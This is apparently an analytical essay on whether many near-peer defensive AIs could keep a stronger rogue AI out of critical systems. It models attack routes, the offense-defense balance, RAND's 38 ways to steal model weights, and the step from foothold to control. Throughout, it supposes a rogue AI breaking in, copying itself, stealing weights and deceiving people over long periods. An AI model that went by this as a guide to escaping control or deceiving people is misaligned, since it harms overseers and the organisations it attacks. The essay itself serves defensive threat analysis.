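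In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) use the same formula to estimate how likely a company is to face a ransomware attack. With 50 gangs that each attack 100 of 5,000 companies a year, it gives 64%, reasonably close to the share of organisations that ransomware has hit in recent years. The match only weakly supports the formula, because the researchers chose the number of companies partly to get a realistic result.

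### When routes or targets fail together

The formula assumes that finding one route open doesn't make another more likely to be open, but in real organisations it usually does. A hospital with one overworked administrator probably has old software, old passwords and careless settings all at once. If the routes are as closely linked as the numbers allow, P equals the largest chance for any single route, which is 50% in the first row of the table and 40% once code is nearly closed. However the routes are linked, fixing code can't bring P below 40%, because the attacker still has that chance of getting in by phoning the help desk.

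Attempts can also affect each other. A failed phone call may put the staff on alert, while a stolen email account may make the next call more convincing.

Links between targets matter even more. Suppose the 20 targets use the same login provider, software and defending AI, so they share every weakness. The chance of at least one foothold then falls from 98% to 19%. But the average number of footholds stays at 3.7, because an attacker that gets into one target gets into all 20.

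Whether independent or identical targets are worse for the defenders depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker that needs only one foothold does better against independent targets. But in the scenario that Buterin answers, Consensus-1 would have to disable every country's defences at once. The chance of getting into all of 20 targets is 19% if they are identical and less than one in a hundred trillion if they are independent. This supports Buterin's argument, provided that countries don't all rely on the same suppliers and the same AI.

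### Evidence that attackers switch

The first calculation assumes that intruders give up when a route closes, and the second assumes that they try another. Each route's share of break-ins can't show which is right, because the shares always add up to 100%. If break-ins through code flaws became rare, the other shares would rise even if no intruders had switched routes.

Bank fraud provides better evidence, because the losses from each method can rise or fall separately. Böhme and Moore (2010) report that after British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops declined, as the banks had expected. But criminals kept cloning cards and used them to withdraw money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud by phone and online, where the seller never sees the card, also rose far more than the banks had forecast. Online shopping was growing anyway,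 which may explain some of that rise, but not the withdrawals abroad.

The evidence from recent intrusions is thinner. When companies adopted passkeys, some callers began to target passkey set-up. The criminal in AWS's report mostly switched victims instead of routes. A criminal who wants money can switch either, but an attacker that needs one particular target can only switch routes.

Böhme and Moore model this pattern as the "iterated weakest link". A defender faces 25 possible attacks and is unsure which is cheapest for the attacker. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable, and the defender can then block it. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who must choose all defences in advance buys 12 and suffers an attack in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who can respond to attacks starts with 9 defences and suffers an attack in 6.1% of rounds, but earns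 a 53% return on security spending instead of 31%, so it can be rational to let the attacker reveal the weak points.

That makes sense in their example, where each attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million. It would be a bad way to protect a power grid from an AI that needs to succeed only once. Against such an attacker, the defender has to close routes that nobody has used yet, which is harder to justify in a budget.

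### Why more defenders help more with code

The optimistic argument relies on there being many near-peer defenders. Whether their number helps depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied this for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. He pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts (the weakest-link rule) and sometimes only the largest (the best-shot rule), whereas economists had usually assumed that contributions add up.

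Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer systems and illustrated them with city walls:

- **Total effort:** the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work.
- **Weakest link:** the wall protects the city only as well as its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** there are several walls, and only the highest matters.

Finding flaws in widely used software is close to a "best shot" problem, in which the outcome depends on the most successful defender. If one defender among thousands finds a flaw and reports it, a single fix can protect everyone who installs it. This is the strongest reason to think that many AIs could together make up for being individually weaker than the leading AI.

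The other routes are closer to weakest link. A hospital that cancels a key doesn't protect the hospital next door. Each has to fix its own settings and give its own help desk a call-back rule, and an attacker that can reach one through the other only has to get into the more careless one. Code security is also weakest link when owners have to install the fixes, although finding the flaws is best shot.

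In Varian's model, each participant weighs the value of a reliable system against the cost of effort. Under total effort, the participant with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. Under weakest link, the participant with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level for everyone, because extra effort by the others would be wasted. So when participants' costs differ, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. The weakest-link system becomes less reliable because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is very expensive, such as a small clinic with no IT staff. If all participants are identical, adding more does it no harm.

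The usual remedy is a minimum standard. In the simulation by Hastings and Sethumadhavan, companies that had to spend at least 2% of their resources on security each round did better than companies free to make the best decisions for themselves. The researchers treat this as evidence that security is a weakest-link problem. The result comes only from a simulation, and the curve that converts spending into protection is partly a guess, but it illustrates how a group can be badly protected even when no member makes a mistake.

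Varian also briefly considers an attacker, whose effort offsets the defender's. If security costs the defender less, relative to what it has at stake, than attacking costs the attacker, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the defender must make its maximum effort and still faces attacks. AI lowers costs on both sides, but a rogue AI that wanted control badly enough would be hard to deter by making attacks more expensive.

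### What happens when both sides scale up

Both sides will probably put far more AI effort into finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this before language models could do much of the work. Suppose a system contains N flaws, the attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, and the defender enough to find D. If their discoveries are unrelated, the expected number of flaws known only to the attacker is

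S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction the defender missed. With 100 flaws, the formula gives:

| Flaws the defender finds | Left for an equal attacker | Left for an attacker with twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because each finds flaws the other missed. Further effort helps the defender, who starts to run out of flaws to find. At 90 flaws, being twice as capable gains the attacker almost nothing. This is probably the best formal support for the optimistic argument, since it describes how a weaker defender could hold off a stronger attacker.

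The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, so in practice the defender would have to find flaws faster than developers add them. The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, which Verizon's patching figures contradict. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and Anthropic now thinks that different AI models increasingly do. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that the result depends on companies investing in defence.

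The same pattern can appear in other kinds of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

1. At any single point, a defender who makes the maximum effort reduces the attacker's success to about zero.
2. With enough investment, the defender can do this at every point.
3. With less investment, the attacker can find a point that the defender has left relatively uncovered.
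4. The attack as a whole fails only if it fails at every point.

Code flaws roughly meet all four conditions, but the other routes fit the first two less well. Training cannot make a help-desk clerk impossible to deceive, although a strict rule about resets comes closer. A company can cancel every leaked key it finds, but developers keep leaking new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe left the study of attacks that rely on deceiving people to future work.

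The fourth condition means that heavy spending pays off only once the defender has covered everything. The historical example given is the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. It didn't cover the border with Belgium, and the German war plan took advantage of that. A wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. Similarly, even very good AI code scanning leaves attackers the other routes in unless defenders work on those too.

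So we can't tell from these models whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that how to steer the balance towards safety remains an open question, and notes that tools for finding flaws can help attackers too.

### Whether the gaps favour the stronger AI

The evidence from every route supports the claim that code scanning leaves gaps. People often merge this with a second claim, that the gaps favour the strongest AI over its near-peers. The second claim is only partly true, because attackers of any ability can use some of the gaps.

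| Entry route | Can a defender's AI see it? | Can the defender fix it without another person's decision? | Does a stronger attacker do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown code flaw | Mostly yes | Yes, if the defender owns the code | Yes, much better |
| Flaw with a published fix | Yes, on known machines | Often not, because updates can interrupt work | Only a little |
| Leaked credential | Only where it has permission to look | Yes for the issuer, usually not for the customer | Little once it has the credential, more in collecting and sorting them |
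| Misconfiguration | Mostly, except for forgotten systems and unclear intentions | Only under rules that people agreed in advance | Little for one open page, more for a chain of permissions |
| Deceiving a person | Only on channels it monitors | No, managers have to set the rules | Yes, where one person can grant access |

The last column matters because a route that helps everyone equally gives defenders some advantages. Weaker attackers will already be using it, so defenders get plenty of warning. A weaker AI can also find the leaked password first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes a related point, that the leader in a field approaching a performance ceiling may have little or no advantage left. Reading a public storage bucket is already at that ceiling, because a stronger AI can't do it any better than a weaker one. But the stronger AI can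 still get in this way, even with no advantage over anyone else.

A numerical example shows how the two claims differ. A weaker attacker has the same illustrative chances as before with credentials and settings, but only 0.10 with code and 0.20 with people. Nearly closing the code route leaves the stronger attacker a chance of 0.05 and the weaker one 0.01, while nearly closing the people route leaves both at 0.05.

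| Illustrative case | Stronger attacker | Weaker attacker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All routes fairly open | 85% | 65% | 21 points |
| Code nearly closed | 72% | 61% | 11 points |
| Code and people nearly closed | 56% | 54% | 2 points |

In this example, code scanning removes about half of the stronger attacker's advantage but only slightly reduces how often it gets in. That is encouraging for someone who worries mainly about the leader pulling ahead of everyone else, but not for someone who worries about the leader getting in at all, because it still succeeds more than half the time even in the last row.

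#### Long chains reward ability

A small advantage at each step grows over a long attack. If a stronger AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time and a weaker one 80% of the time, the stronger one has about a 60% chance of completing ten steps in a row (0.95¹⁰) and the weaker one about 11% (0.80¹⁰). The pattern was similar on AISI's practice network, where the leading American models got through 1.7 times as many steps as Kimi K3 on average but completed the whole attack six or seven times as often.

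These percentages are illustrative, and they understate the chances of an attacker that can retry a failed step unnoticed. Retrying would help the weaker AI more, because it fails more often. Good monitoring makes retrying harder, so it might lower both attackers' chances while preserving more of the stronger AI's advantage.

Deceiving people could work the same way. Fooling a careless clerk in one phone call takes little skill, but keeping up a deception for two years as a trusted volunteer in a software project requires avoiding mistakes repeatedly. Nobody has tested how much better a leading AI would be at such a long deception than one slightly behind it.

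### Footholds that lead nowhere

An optimist could reply that most footholds are worthless. For example, controlling a hospital's lobby display doesn't give an intruder access to patient records. If only 1 foothold in 20 is useful, the 98% chance of gaining a foothold across 20 well-defended targets becomes about a 17% chance of gaining a useful one.

The reply is weaker against an attacker that can try many targets. With the same numbers and 100 targets, the chance of at least one useful foothold is 61%, and with 1,000 it is above 99.9%. With AI, each further attempt takes little effort. Which footholds are useful also depends on the attacker's purpose. An AI trying to run copies of itself could use almost any powerful server, while one trying to obtain a particular laboratory's secrets would need a foothold connected to that laboratory. A contractor's home computer may look useless until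 the contractor logs in to a client's network from it.

### Whether valuable targets escape the problem

A better reply is that the most important targets are also the best protected. The companies that build advanced AI are a good test of this, because they are rich, know a lot about security, and hold model weights that states and criminals would like to steal. Weights are the numbers that encode what a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions.

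The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, in nine categories. The last column below is a rough judgement, not RAND's.

| Category | Ways | Does scanning code help? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Yes |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Mostly no |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Partly |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | No |
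| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Partly |
| Reaching isolated networks and eavesdropping | 3 | Mostly no |
| Physical access | 7 | No |
| Supply chain | 3 | Partly |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | No |

About seven of the 38 ways to steal weights on RAND's list are plainly code flaws, and several others, such as a deliberate backdoor in a product, might show up in a scan. The rest include guessed passwords, a forgotten second copy of the weights, bribery, planting a job candidate, and a military takeover. RAND doesn't treat the 38 as equally likely, so seven out of 38 isn't an estimate of how often thieves would use code flaws. An AI would also need human helpers for most of the physical attacks.

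RAND concludes that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect an organisation from the others. It rates eight of the 38 attacks on its list as probably out of reach for criminal gangs and insiders but within reach of leading states. Most of the attacks therefore don't seem to require the very best attackers, although greater resources may still make success more likely.

These ratings are for an average technology company with only basic security, so they don't show how well the best-protected targets do. For those targets, RAND cites past breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme. These well-known breaches don't show how many attacks failed, but they do show that wealth and expertise aren't enough to keep every attacker out.

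RAND also describes five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable class of attacker. The third, against criminal syndicates and insiders, includes reducing the number of people who can reach the weights, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, having two independent layers of security, and checking suppliers. RAND quotes security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that when an attacker keeps trying, the real weakness is how much of the system is exposed, and any particular bug is "just a detail". So a valuable target can protect itself much better than an average one, but only by defending every route. In the illustrative table, the target has to get from 85% to 19%, but better code alone gets it only to 72%.

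#### What has changed since 2024

The experts disagreed widely in 2024 about who could have direct access to large numbers of zero-days. Project Glasswing's results suggest that a large supply of unknown flaws no longer requires a state's resources, although not every flaw would give an attacker a way in. RAND had warned that its ratings described only what was feasible at the time.

Developers also have to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. They are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a thief could learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND suggests that most leading developers might already be using the measures at its lower security levels. That is a guess about common practice,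 and even a leading developer can miss something basic, as Anthropic did with the public files on its website.

Attackers may also become more persistent. Each of RAND's 2024 ratings is for a single operation, and repeated operations raise the chance that one succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 independent attempts have a 51% chance of at least one success. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study of how much AI helps human attackers, advises companies to prepare for this persistence and to keep patching known flaws. Repetition doesn't help against every defence, since a passkey that doesn't work on a fake site the first time won't work on later attempts either.

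Real measurements could eventually replace the invented probabilities, but the tests aren't ready. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents are now too capable for the simpler tests to be useful, and that a useful test probably needs human defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests are much more complicated and expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

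### From a foothold to control

The last reply is that getting in isn't the same as taking control. An intruder with one employee's account may still have to find the important systems, gain further permissions and avoid detection. The chance of control is

chance of a foothold × chance of getting from the foothold to control

Industry figures that Hastings and Sethumadhavan use provide some evidence about the second term. In those figures, defenders stop an average of 28% of ransomware attacks before the attackers encrypt any data. If the same share applied after entry, the 72% chance of a foothold in the earlier example would become a 52% chance of serious harm. That estimate is probably too low, because some of the stopped attacks may never have got in, and because data theft can do serious harm without any encryption.

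An organisation can do much better with several independent barriers inside. If each of three barriers stops half of the intruders who reach it, the 72% falls to 9%. But adding barriers lengthens the chain, which favours the stronger attacker because it reduces the leader's chances by a smaller proportion than the near-peers'.

Some barriers avoid this problem because greater intelligence doesn't help an intruder get past them. Model weights can take up terabytes, and RAND's fourth security level includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. If the limit were 100 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte would take about 116 days, and the defenders would have that long to notice. To get the weights sooner, a stronger AI would have to find a flaw in the hardware, use another copy of the weights, or persuade someone to raise the limit.
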